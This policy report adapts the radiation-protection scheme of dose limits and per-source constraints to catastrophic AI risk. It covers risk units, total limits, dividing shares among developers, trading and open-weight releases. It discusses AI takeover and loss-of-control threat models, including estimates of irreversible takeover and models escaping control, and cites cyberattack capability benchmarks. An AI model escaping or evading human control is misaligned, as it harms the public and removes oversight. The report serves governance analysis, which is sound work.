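Anterola and colleagues' results differ greatly across the three kinds of risk they study. For cyberattacks, they judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026, but it still tests for cyber capabilities.

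The cyber thresholds also differ in that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. The same model could therefore be rated High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if only a few trusted users had access to it.

The cyber calculation has some evidence behind it, but not enough to produce a reliable figure. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. It estimates capability from tests in which AI systems attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, but success there does not show how often a real attack would work. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and release factors themselves, for illustration.

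For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm. An assessor measures AI progress, establishes the normal trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. They say this covers the language of all three companies, although the companies' thresholds differ. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its "Critical" risk level is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind refers only to a substantial acceleration.

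#### A floor is not a cap on the sum

A common minimum threshold would not cap total risk. Suppose regulators set it at $200 million of added harm a year per model. Three models that each added $125 million would all fall below it and need no further safeguards, but together they would add $375 million if different criminals used them (own example). As with power stations that share a constraint, the total depends on how many models there are. A threshold is also weaker than a constraint in that it determines when a company must act but not how much risk may remain afterwards, unless the regulator sets a figure for that too.

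The method could still help to cap the total. It would stop companies from competing by loosening the thresholds at which they act, and it expresses different kinds of misuse in one unit, as effective dose does for different kinds of radiation. It measures each model's added harm against a world without AI, so a competitor's carelessness would not reduce that figure. The drawback is double counting, as with the group that could use any of three models for one attack. To get an industry-wide total, an assessor would have to estimate the harm from all the models together instead of adding up each company's figures.

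## What an AI total would measure and how high it could be

An assessor needs a unit for estimating the total harm from all AI models, and a regulator then has to decide how much harm to allow. The ICRP's scheme sets a limit on the total radiation dose and a smaller constraint on each source. No published proposal appears to apply the full scheme to AI, but several contain parts of it.

### The nearest proposals

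Some proposed risk budgets cover only one organisation. *CENTRY* (2026) sets separate maximum risks for an AI system's data, hardware and models, then adds them to get the system's total. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a developer has an overall risk budget and may allocate more of it to coding ability, for example, which makes cyberattacks more likely.

*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, from an online project on budgeting AI risk, compares dividing an AI risk budget among organisations with dividing the world's remaining carbon budget. It gives the carbon budget as about 400 billion tonnes from 2023 if warming is to stay within 1.5°C. But AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

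Other proposals are international. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommends a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one AI system. The cap would not limit how many systems developers could train just below it. The treaty described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* would pause AI when government AI safety institutes judge its risks unacceptable. This would test overall risk, but the institutes would decide what "unacceptable" means.

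The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes closest to a two-tier scheme. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI) from each company over a coming period. The government would cap that risk, for example at 1% per company per month. The project derives this figure from a total for three companies, but the legal cap would apply only to individual companies. A fourth company would raise the total unless the government recalculated the cap.

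### A counterpart for dose

Effective dose can be added across sources, operators can predict it before a plant opens, and regulators assume that it is proportional to harm. The table gives this report's own assessment of four possible AI counterparts on these three criteria.

| Unit | Adds across developers | Can be estimated in advance | Tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a defined catastrophe | Nearly, if the risks are small and separate | Poorly | Only as far as the definition allows |
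| Expected deaths a year | Yes, if assessors count each death once | Very poorly | Yes, apart from harm other than deaths |
| Capability scores | No | Fairly well | Partly |
| Training compute | Yes, as a number of calculations | Very well | Weakly |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, to be used only to pick out models for closer inspection. Adding up compute can mislead because ten small models may be unable to do what one large model can, even if together they took as much compute to train. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts in 2024, found wide agreement that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too dangerous. Some experts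 liked that outsiders can verify compute, while others thought companies could game it. A plan described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would share the cost of a catastrophe among companies, and would estimate how risky each company is by combining its compute with its AI revenue.

Capability scores are more closely related to harm, but they can't be added together. If two models each solve 60% of a set of hacking problems, their combined score is not 120%. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* similarly describes Anthropic's safety levels as an ordinal measure of catastrophic risk, which ranks models without showing how much riskier one is than another. Koessler and colleagues point out that harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared.

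Expected deaths can be added together even when the events are connected, but the rarest outcomes can dominate the sum. A one in a million yearly chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, 80 times as many as a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people (own calculation). The total would therefore depend mostly on the estimate that assessors know least about.

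The yearly probability of a defined catastrophe avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes making developers liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm may come from one event or build up over any 12 months. Twenty incidents that each killed five people in a year would therefore count as a catastrophe, though they would not under a definition limited to single events.

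A probability of this kind is the most workable unit for a total risk limit, as long as regulators set separate limits for catastrophes of very different sizes. Capability tests could still supply the evidence for estimating it, just as a nuclear operator measures what it releases and calculates the dose from that.

### From test results to a probability

Koessler and colleagues argued for connecting capability thresholds to risk. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, set in advance. A company that measures the risk from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit can hold both to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may accidentally allow far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the results are acceptable after seeing them.

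They nonetheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. A company would first set a risk threshold and map the ways in which a capability could lead to harm. It would then estimate the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high and the safeguards that would bring it back down. In an invented example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, the developer must apply a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage per year below 1%.

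Anterola and colleagues attempted this kind of calculation for cyberattacks. Even their starting point, the yearly cost of cybercrime, is uncertain by a factor of ten. The estimate they use combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. It therefore counts the cost of defence but not stolen intellectual property. They warn that it doesn't match the harm defined in California's law, which counts property damage from a single incident.

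Errors grow when an assessor multiplies uncertain numbers. Suppose the number of attacks, their success rate and the harm from each successful attack are all uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If all three estimates are too low by that much, their product is too low by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about 7 (own calculations).

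Uncertainty can also raise the average risk. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate of the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The average is then about 5 in 10,000, or about 50 times the middle estimate, because the high values raise it far more than the low values reduce it (own calculation, assuming a lognormal distribution). A company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the middle estimate but not on the average, so the regulator would have to specify which one counts.

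The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. If three assessors with equal weight put a company's risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, and most of it comes from the 10% estimate (own example). The company would have a strong reason to lobby the assessor who gave that estimate, and the project expects companies to put pressure on assessors. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to influence the final figure.

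The ICRP handles uncertainty in dose by fixing its models by convention. AI regulators could also adopt one standard method for turning test results and safeguards into a probability (this report's extension of the ICRP's method). This would stop companies from choosing flattering assumptions and make their figures comparable. But the ICRP based its conversion from dose to risk on decades of data about atomic bomb survivors. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a shared method might give every company the same wrong answer. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, from the same project as the carbon comparison, calls verification the weakest link in AI safety because current tests lack the track record of industrial safety audits.

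### One person or everyone

The dose limit protects an individual, but an AI catastrophe could harm everyone at once. Suppose AI gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. If the deaths are independent, AI kills about 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people each year. If the whole risk comes from a single event that would kill everyone, AI kills nobody in almost every year. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year in both cases (own calculation), and each person faces the same risk, so a limit on individual risk would treat the two cases alike.

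Regulators in many industries set separate limits on the probability of events that kill many people. To keep expected deaths the same, they have to cut the permitted probability tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. Some cut it by more than that because a disaster can do harm that a death count leaves out, as the ICRP argued about contaminated land.

According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators accept a yearly risk of one in a million to an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator copying an established standard would therefore have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

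If expected deaths are held constant, even the looser figure of one in a million for 1,000 deaths becomes about 1 in 8 trillion for extinction, or 8 billion deaths (own calculation). No assessor could show that an AI industry met a limit that low.

Many people would also object that counting deaths understates how bad extinction is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. If we arbitrarily assume that humanity would otherwise have 100 billion descendants, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction means an expected loss of 1 million future lives a year, in addition to 80,000 present ones (own calculation).

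Others reply that someone who is never born loses nothing, so they would reject this sum, though they may still care about the end of everything people have built together. A regulator can give extinction its own, lower limit without settling the argument. Under a single limit for every event that kills 100 people or more, a company could reduce the risk of small disasters and take a greater risk of extinction without exceeding the limit. The AI Futures Project also wants several thresholds, from catastrophe up to extinction.

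### Figures proposed so far

Other industries have more established figures. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare how risk is managed in AI, nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They report that American reactor operators must keep the yearly probability of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor. The table lists such figures beside the two for AI.

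| Event | Whose risk | Highest yearly probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three companies, each at the AI Futures Project's cap | About 30% (own calculation) | What the United States could achieve alone |
| More than $500 million in damage | One AI developer | 1% | Invented example |
| Death of one member of the public | All regulated radiation sources, at the dose limit | 5 in 100,000 | Judgement of what is unacceptable |
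| At least 100 deaths | One British nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 | Regulator's target |
| Large radioactive release | One American reactor | 1 in a million | Regulator's threshold |

The AI Futures Project's figure is at least 6,000 times any of the three from the nuclear industry (own calculation), although the event it covers is far worse. In the project's example, moving from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project supposes that regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It divides that total among three companies to get an average of roughly 1% per company per month, and would allow more in the later, riskier months.

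The AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold "enormously high". It asked how far one country could reduce the risk without losing its lead, whereas the ICRP asked what level of harm people would widely regard as unacceptable. The project's answer may be useful to a government, but it does not show that anyone should accept a 40% risk of disaster.

With a monthly cap, the total risk also depends on how long the period lasts. Three companies, each at 1% a month, have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months, which is close to the intended total. If regulation stretched that period to 30 months, the risk would reach about 60% (own calculations). To keep the total the same, the monthly cap would have to fall as the period grew longer.

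Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows the same problem with a model that uses the project's judgements as inputs. He sets the ceiling on monthly risk at the level that would delay developers by one year. If companies slow down only enough to stay under it, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 64.5%. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month when the risk at full speed is 75%, but 0.18% when that risk is 5%. The ceiling varies because Gan derives it from the delay, so it cannot show how much risk is tolerable.

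#### Estimates of the actual risk

The 75% estimate is well above most others. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was reportedly 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records and 3% among specialists. A 2023 survey of AI researchers reportedly found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. These figures predate today's systems and should be checked against the original publications before use.

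Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's estimates come to about 5 in 100,000 a year for the forecasters and 4 in 10,000 for the specialists. The AI Futures Project's estimate comes to about 60% a year during the dangerous period (own calculations). A regulator could not determine the risk from estimates that vary this widely, but even the lowest is about five times the British limit on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people at one nuclear site. If these estimates are even roughly right, the risk from AI already exceeds any limit copied from the nuclear industry.

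### When the risk is already too high

The ICRP applies dose limits only to planned exposure. For exposure that already exists, such as radon in homes, regulators work towards a reference level instead.

In this report's own extension of the distinction to AI, models that people have already downloaded would count as existing risk, since nobody can recall every copy. New training runs and releases would count as planned risk, as would models that a company still runs on its own servers and could switch off. If every current activity counted as existing, companies could escape the limit by starting work before it took effect.

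If existing risk alone exceeded the total risk limit, no new models could be added until that risk fell. Gan's model separates the danger of having an AI model in use, which continues month after month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in development removes only the second danger, so it cannot meet a limit below the risk that the current AI model already poses.

Safety research can lower both, but it takes time. In the same scenario, without any protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so they would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

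A regulator could meanwhile set a temporary ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the risk halved every year, it would fall below the limit after seven years, and the total risk over that time would be about 2%, compared with about 7% if the yearly risk had stayed at 1% (own calculation). The temporary ceiling should remain separate from the limit, or people may come to regard whatever is achievable now as safe.

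### What the total would count

An AI total could leave out harm that would occur without AI. For misuse such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk that AI causes. An AI that escapes human control creates a new risk, so all of that risk would count. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company's baseline includes its competitors' expected models, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

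An AI total also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover 12 months, but note that someone who uses AI to develop a biological weapon may take several years. A rule that counted only harm within the year of release would miss that attack. Radiation regulators solve the same problem with the dose commitment, which includes the future doses that a release will cause. An AI regulator could similarly count all the future risk that one year's releases create, though this application to AI is our own.

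A national total would also have to include the risk from foreign developers, since their models could harm the country's citizens, just as a Channel Islander's dose includes releases from La Hague. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and foreign developers accounted for 8 in 100,000, domestic developers would have 2 in 100,000 left. The AI Futures Project would instead relax the American threshold if China accelerated. Both Chinese and American developers would then add more to the total risk, though relaxing the threshold may make sense as a strategy in a race.

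State programmes belong in the total for the same reason. A military laboratory's AI could cause the same catastrophe as a company's, but secrecy may prevent independent assessors from examining it. The regulator could set aside part of the limit for programmes it cannot inspect, which would leave less for everyone else.

### Who could set it

Companies are poorly placed to choose the limit because they don't bear the whole loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. They race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. If they chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not estimates.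 The joint payoff also leaves out losses to the public, so a government that counted them would have reason to want an even lower risk.

Voluntary agreements have not filled the gap. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

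Behrens and Özcan find that in the four industries they studied, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define it. But the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that governments could enforce and outsiders could verify.

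One way to combine these views is to divide the work as the ICRP and governments do. In this report's own application of that model to AI, an international scientific body could publish estimates of AI risk and the consequences of several possible limits. Elected governments would then choose among the limits, since scientists have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Countries without AI companies would also need a say, because their citizens would share the risk of a global catastrophe.

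An AI regulator would also need a counterpart to the ICRP's principle of justification, because a model could meet the limit without being worth its risk. A model that finds new antibiotics and one that writes better advertisements might carry the same risk and both meet the limit, but a regulator could reasonably approve only the first. Benefits are harder to measure for AI because it has many uses. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimate an industry's benefits from company revenue, a method that could overlook a major scientific discovery.

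## Dividing a total among AI developers

Once a government has chosen a total risk limit, it must decide how much of that risk each developer may use. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is a 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000) chance of a catastrophe per year. If five developers get equal shares, each has a developer constraint of 2 in 100,000. All five can then use their whole share without breaching the limit, as long as the total risk is the sum of their individual risks.

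If a sixth developer also got a share of 2 in 100,000, the total could reach 12 in 100,000, or 1.2 in 10,000, which is over the limit. To stay within it, the regulator would have to cut every developer's share to about 1.7 in 100,000 (own calculations). That would be awkward if the first five had already released models that use their full shares.

### Shares that add up to more than the limit

Radiation regulators avoid this recalculation by setting a constraint that doesn't depend on the number of plants. The usual figure of 0.3 mSv is 30% of the public limit. If an AI regulator applied the same percentage to a total limit of 1 in 10,000, each developer could create a risk of up to 3 in 100,000, and five developers doing so would create a total risk of 1.5 in 10,000 (own calculation). Every developer would have complied, so the regulator would have no obvious company to order to cut back.

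*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a similar weakness in some pollution schemes. These schemes reward each company for staying below its baseline but don't cap total pollution, so it can grow as new companies arrive.

The 30% rule would still work if one developer dominated. If the largest developer accounts for at least 30% of the total and keeps to 3 in 100,000, the total can't exceed 10 in 100,000. For example, five developers at 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in 100,000 add up to 6. With five equal developers, each accounts for 20%, and the rule fails because the total could reach 15 in 100,000 (own calculations).

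There is less reason to expect a dominant source in AI than near a power station. Distance usually protects a plant's neighbours from the next plant, but a global catastrophe would reach everyone, whichever developer caused it. The leading companies can also be close in capability. On the 32-step simulated cyberattack that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of April 2026 each completed 22 steps on average. But Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's in 2 of 10, and differences in safeguards could widen the gap in risk.

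The rule could also work if developers left part of their ceilings unused. Five developers would together stay within the limit if they used, on average, no more than two-thirds of their ceilings (own calculation). Most British nuclear sites use far less than that, but AI companies are racing each other, and a regulator shouldn't assume they will stay below their ceilings unless it checks every year. The 30% figure is more useful as a maximum for any one developer, combined with individual shares that add up to no more than the limit.

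### What counts as one source

The regulator also has to decide what receives a share. According to the ICRP, the definition of a source generally depends on the plan for reducing the exposure. For AI, the source could be a company, a model, a training run or a deployment. Companies could exploit any of these definitions, and each could lead an assessor to count the same risk twice (own assessment).

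| Source | How a company could get extra allowances | How the same risk could count twice |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Move a project into a subsidiary | Two companies that build a model together both report it |
| Model | Sell variants of one model under several names | Variants share a flaw, and each report includes it |
| Training run | Split the training into stages and call each a run | A later run builds on an earlier model and includes its dangers |
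| Deployment | Offer one model through many products | The developer and its customer both report the same possible attack |

A rule based on training runs would also miss risk that arises after training. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on the simulated attack when testers let models use 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Someone with a bigger budget can therefore get more dangerous work out of the same trained model.

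The company is the best unit to hold the main share. Its managers control training, security, testing and access, and can move money to wherever it reduces risk most. This fits the British test for a single source of radioactive waste, which is whether a facility or group of facilities can be optimised as a whole. To stop companies from splitting up to gain extra shares, the regulator should treat all businesses under common control as one developer. It should also count models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm too.

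Equal shares would also discourage mergers. Two developers each allowed a risk of 2 in 100,000 would be allowed only 2 in 100,000 in total after merging, so they might stay separate on paper while working as one. A regulator would have to look at who makes each developer's decisions as well as who owns it.

#### Budgets inside a company

A company could then divide its share among its models and systems. *CENTRY*, the framework that splits one AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, shows how this might work. It measures risk as expected harm, but the same arithmetic applies to small probabilities. Suppose a company with a share of 2 in 100,000 allots 0.5 to data, 0.5 to hardware and 1 to models, and the actual risks are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2. The total of 1.6 is below the company's share, but the framework would still call for action because the models have exceeded their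 part (own example).

CENTRY infers these three risks from the system's behavior because nobody can observe them directly, so its guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates. It treats the split as a practical convention, since data, hardware and models can interact to cause harm. It sets no budget across developers and omits interactions among several AI systems, though terms for these could be added later. A company could use CENTRY to manage its share of the total, but a regulator would have to decide the size of that share some other way.

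### One model, thousands of deployers

Many companies build products on models they did not develop. Suppose 4,000 businesses use one developer's model. If each had its own constraint of 2 in 100,000, the constraints would total 8 in 100, which is 800 times the limit. If they divided a single share of 2 in 100,000, each would get 5 in a billion, which is far too small for anyone to check (own calculations).

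The regulator should therefore count the risk of the model as sold, including foreseeable misuse by the customers' users, against the developer's share of the total. Expert opinion broadly supports this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts placed primary responsibility for most AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little on the companies that supply computing infrastructure. The experts were judging who should act, so the results don't measure how much of the risk each group causes.

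Deployers can still add risk of their own, for example by connecting the model to a chemical plant's controls or switching off the developer's monitoring. If each of the 4,000 deployers added a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe, together they would add 0.4 in 100,000, a fifth of the developer's share (own calculation). The developer could keep that much of its share in reserve and set conditions in its contracts with deployers. A deployer that changed the model or its safeguards enough to create a serious new danger would need its own share.

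When an employer's staff work with a radiation source that another company controls, the ICRP holds both companies responsible for protecting the workers and expects them to exchange information. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to tell deployers which uses it had assessed, and deployers would have to report changes and accidents.

Developers may object that they can't supervise thousands of customers, and customers may object that developers would gain too much control over them. The first objection has limited force while the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can monitor use and cut off access. The second is more serious, because a developer could use safety conditions to shut out competing customers. The regulator could reduce that danger by approving standard conditions and hearing appeals.

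### Ways to share the limit

Equal shares are only one way to divide the limit. The table divides it among five developers that differ in size and past risk. The figures are invented, and risks are given as chances in 100,000 per year.

| Developer | Share of users | Risk last year | Equal shares | By users | By past risk | Equal, with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
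| B | 30% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| C | 15% | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| D | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| E | 5% | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Newcomers | none | none | none | none | none | 1 |

#### Equal shares

Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the power that companies use to run AI models, but they argue against equal shares. They consider it unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a newer, smaller company such as Harvey AI. With an equal share, OpenAI would have to turn users away.

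The objection is strong for electricity, because each extra user adds to demand, but weaker for catastrophic risk. A larger customer base may include more people who would misuse a model, but a model that escapes control during training is dangerous before it has any customers. In the table, developer A may need a larger share of the total than E for misuse, but not necessarily for loss of control.

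#### Shares by benefit

A regulator could instead give more room to developers that do more good. Pollution schemes have a version of this called benchmarking, which Bornstein and Bedi adapt for AI. A company's allowance is

allowance = output × benchmark × adjustment

For a steelmaker, output is the tonnes of steel it makes, and the benchmark is the pollution an efficient producer would release per tonne. The adjustment lets a regulator favour or penalise particular companies. A clean producer gets more allowances than it needs and can sell the surplus.

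This rule rewards careful developers, but it doesn't cap the total risk, because allowances grow with output. Suppose the benchmark is a risk of 1 in 100,000 for every 100 million users. With a billion users, the industry's combined allowance is 10 in 100,000, which is the limit. With two billion, it is 20 in 100,000, twice the limit (own calculations). The regulator would have to scale every share down as the industry grew, as it would with a cap on radioactive releases per gigawatt of nuclear capacity.

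User numbers are also a poor measure of benefit. A model that 1,000 scientists use to find new medicines may do more good than a chatbot with 50 million users. A regulator that tried to weigh these benefits when dividing the total would face lobbying from every developer. It would probably do better to consider benefit only when deciding whether to allow a project.

#### Shares by past position

Grandfathering lets each company emit a fixed fraction of its past pollution. In the table, last year's risks add up to 20 in 100,000, so halving each one meets the limit. Existing companies may accept this method more readily because they all make the same proportional cut.

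But developer E gets the largest share because it was the most dangerous, although it has the fewest users. B and D, which took more care, get the smallest shares. If developers knew the rule was coming, they would also have a reason not to reduce their risk beforehand. These problems make grandfathering the worst option for anything beyond a short transition.

#### Auctions

A regulator could also auction shares of the total. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes an auction in a scenario that the project recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, governments delay until 2040 any AI that far exceeds human abilities. They cap the production of robots and computing power, auction tradable permits to companies, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

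*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on robots and computers that pays for a basic income. Companies would find it harder to avoid than an ordinary tax because they would pay before they built anything. Everyone would receive some of the proceeds, but ownership would stay concentrated. A dividend is especially attractive for a risk limit because it would pay the people who bear the risk.

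Dividing a total could be difficult both to calculate and to negotiate. According to *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary that quotes the scenario, the American cap in 2032 would allow 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a robot permit would cost about $200,000. The commentator thinks that price looks low and expects the caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because countries have no obvious point on which to agree. The scheme also caps machines rather than risk, and two companies with the same number of chips may create very different risks.

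An auction favours the richest companies, which aren't necessarily the most useful or the safest. Bornstein and Bedi also fear "AI leakage", or companies moving abroad to avoid paying. They note that many leading pollution schemes give allowances away for the same reason. Leakage would be especially harmful under a cap on catastrophic risk, because a developer that moved abroad would still endanger the country it had left. A government could require a permit from anyone selling AI to its citizens, but the requirement would not cover a foreign laboratory that sold nothing there.

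#### Trading and saving

Companies can trade permits however they first received them. In Bornstein and Bedi's mathematical model, a company chooses how many calculations, x, to run. Let a be the cost of each calculation, b the price of a permit for it, and k a measure of how quickly more computing improves performance. The company's best choice is

without permits: x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

with permits: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

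If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computing, the company runs 29% fewer calculations (own calculation). The number of permits it received free does not appear in the formula, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. In this model, the sharing rule therefore affects how rich each company becomes but not how much it computes, which is determined by the permit price. Bornstein and Bedi take that price as given, so their result shows that a price reduces computing but does not show that the total will stay below a particular cap.

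Trading is riskier when the permits are for a probability. A company trading pollution permits can measure its emissions, but an AI developer may wrongly believe it has room to spare. Suppose E estimates its risk at 0.5 in 100,000 and sells the other 1.5 of its equal share. If its true risk is 2 and everyone else uses all their room, the total is 11.5, which exceeds the cap of 10 (own example). Companies that underestimate their risk are also more likely to sell, because they will believe they have more to spare.

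If developers could trade permits, one rich developer could buy most of the limit. If a power station did the same with a radiation limit, its neighbours would receive a higher dose. An AI catastrophe would be global, so everyone faces the same total risk whichever company holds the permits, but one company could end up controlling the industry. A maximum of 3 in 100,000 per developer would prevent this, because it would take at least four developers to use the whole limit (own calculation).

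Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years. If all five developers saved their shares for four years and used everything in the fifth, the risk in that year would reach 50 in 100,000, five times the limit (own calculation). Radiation workers may average their doses over five years, but each year's dose also has a ceiling. An AI regulator would need a similar ceiling, and the simplest way to set one is to let unused shares expire.

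#### A reserve for newcomers

If existing developers hold the whole limit, a newcomer can enter only by buying part of a competitor's share, which the competitor may refuse to sell. The regulator could avoid this by reserving 1 in 100,000 for newcomers, as in the table's last column. One newcomer could use all of it, or two could have 0.5 in 100,000 each.

An unused reserve lowers the risk for everyone and leaves a margin for mistakes, though existing developers would complain that they had lost a tenth of their allowance to companies that might never appear. A newcomer may object to getting 1 when existing developers each get 1.8. The regulator could respond by recalculating equal shares every few years, with enough notice for existing developers to adjust.

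Equal shares with a reserve seem the best starting point. With them, the regulator doesn't have to measure benefits or reward past carelessness, and developers can't simply buy the right to endanger other people. The regulator could allow limited trading later if risk estimates became good enough.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download and keep a copy, so each release resembles a discharge of long-lived radioactive material. Suppose a developer publishes one model a year, and each model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk for four years, after which better defences make it harmless. The risks build up as follows (own calculations, per 100,000).

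| Year | From this year's model | From earlier models | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 and later | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The yearly risk levels off at 4 in 100,000, which is also the total risk that one model adds over its four years. A regulator that looked only at each new model would see a risk of 1 in 100,000 every time and approve them all. With a constraint of 2 in 100,000, the developer would exceed it in the third year. If it then stopped publishing, its risk would take several years to reach zero.

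The regulator could instead count all the future risk from one year's releases, as with a dose commitment. The developer could then publish a model each year only if each model added a risk of no more than 0.5 in 100,000 in each of the four years (own calculation).

The four-year life is the weakest assumption. Anterola and colleagues warn that unrestricted users can copy a model, retrain it, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools. A published model might therefore become more dangerous as other people improve those tools. If the risk never faded, ten yearly releases would use up the whole limit of 10 in 100,000. But criminals may abandon old models for newer ones. Adding the full risk of each release would then overstate the total.

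When lasting doses are too uncertain to predict, the ICRP falls back on a figure of about 0.1 mSv a year, a third of the 0.3 mSv constraint. Applied to AI, the same proportion would allow an open-weight developer about 0.7 in 100,000 for lasting risk when nobody could estimate how long its models would stay dangerous (own extension).

Discharges are a better comparison for open-weight releases than lost control of a radioactive source, because regulators let plants release small amounts of material that nobody can recover. The rule for sources is stricter. The international safety standards that the ICRP cites require operators never to give up control of a source. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control completely, so that rule, applied literally, would ban every open-weight release. Under the comparison with discharges, regulators would still have to weigh the benefits of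 open models, such as letting outside researchers study them and small companies build on them, when deciding whether a release is justified.

### Small developers

Assessing every small developer would cost a great deal and probably reveal little risk. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act costs companies up to $35,000 a year, excluding certification and some other requirements. That expense would be trivial for a leading developer but might matter to a start-up.

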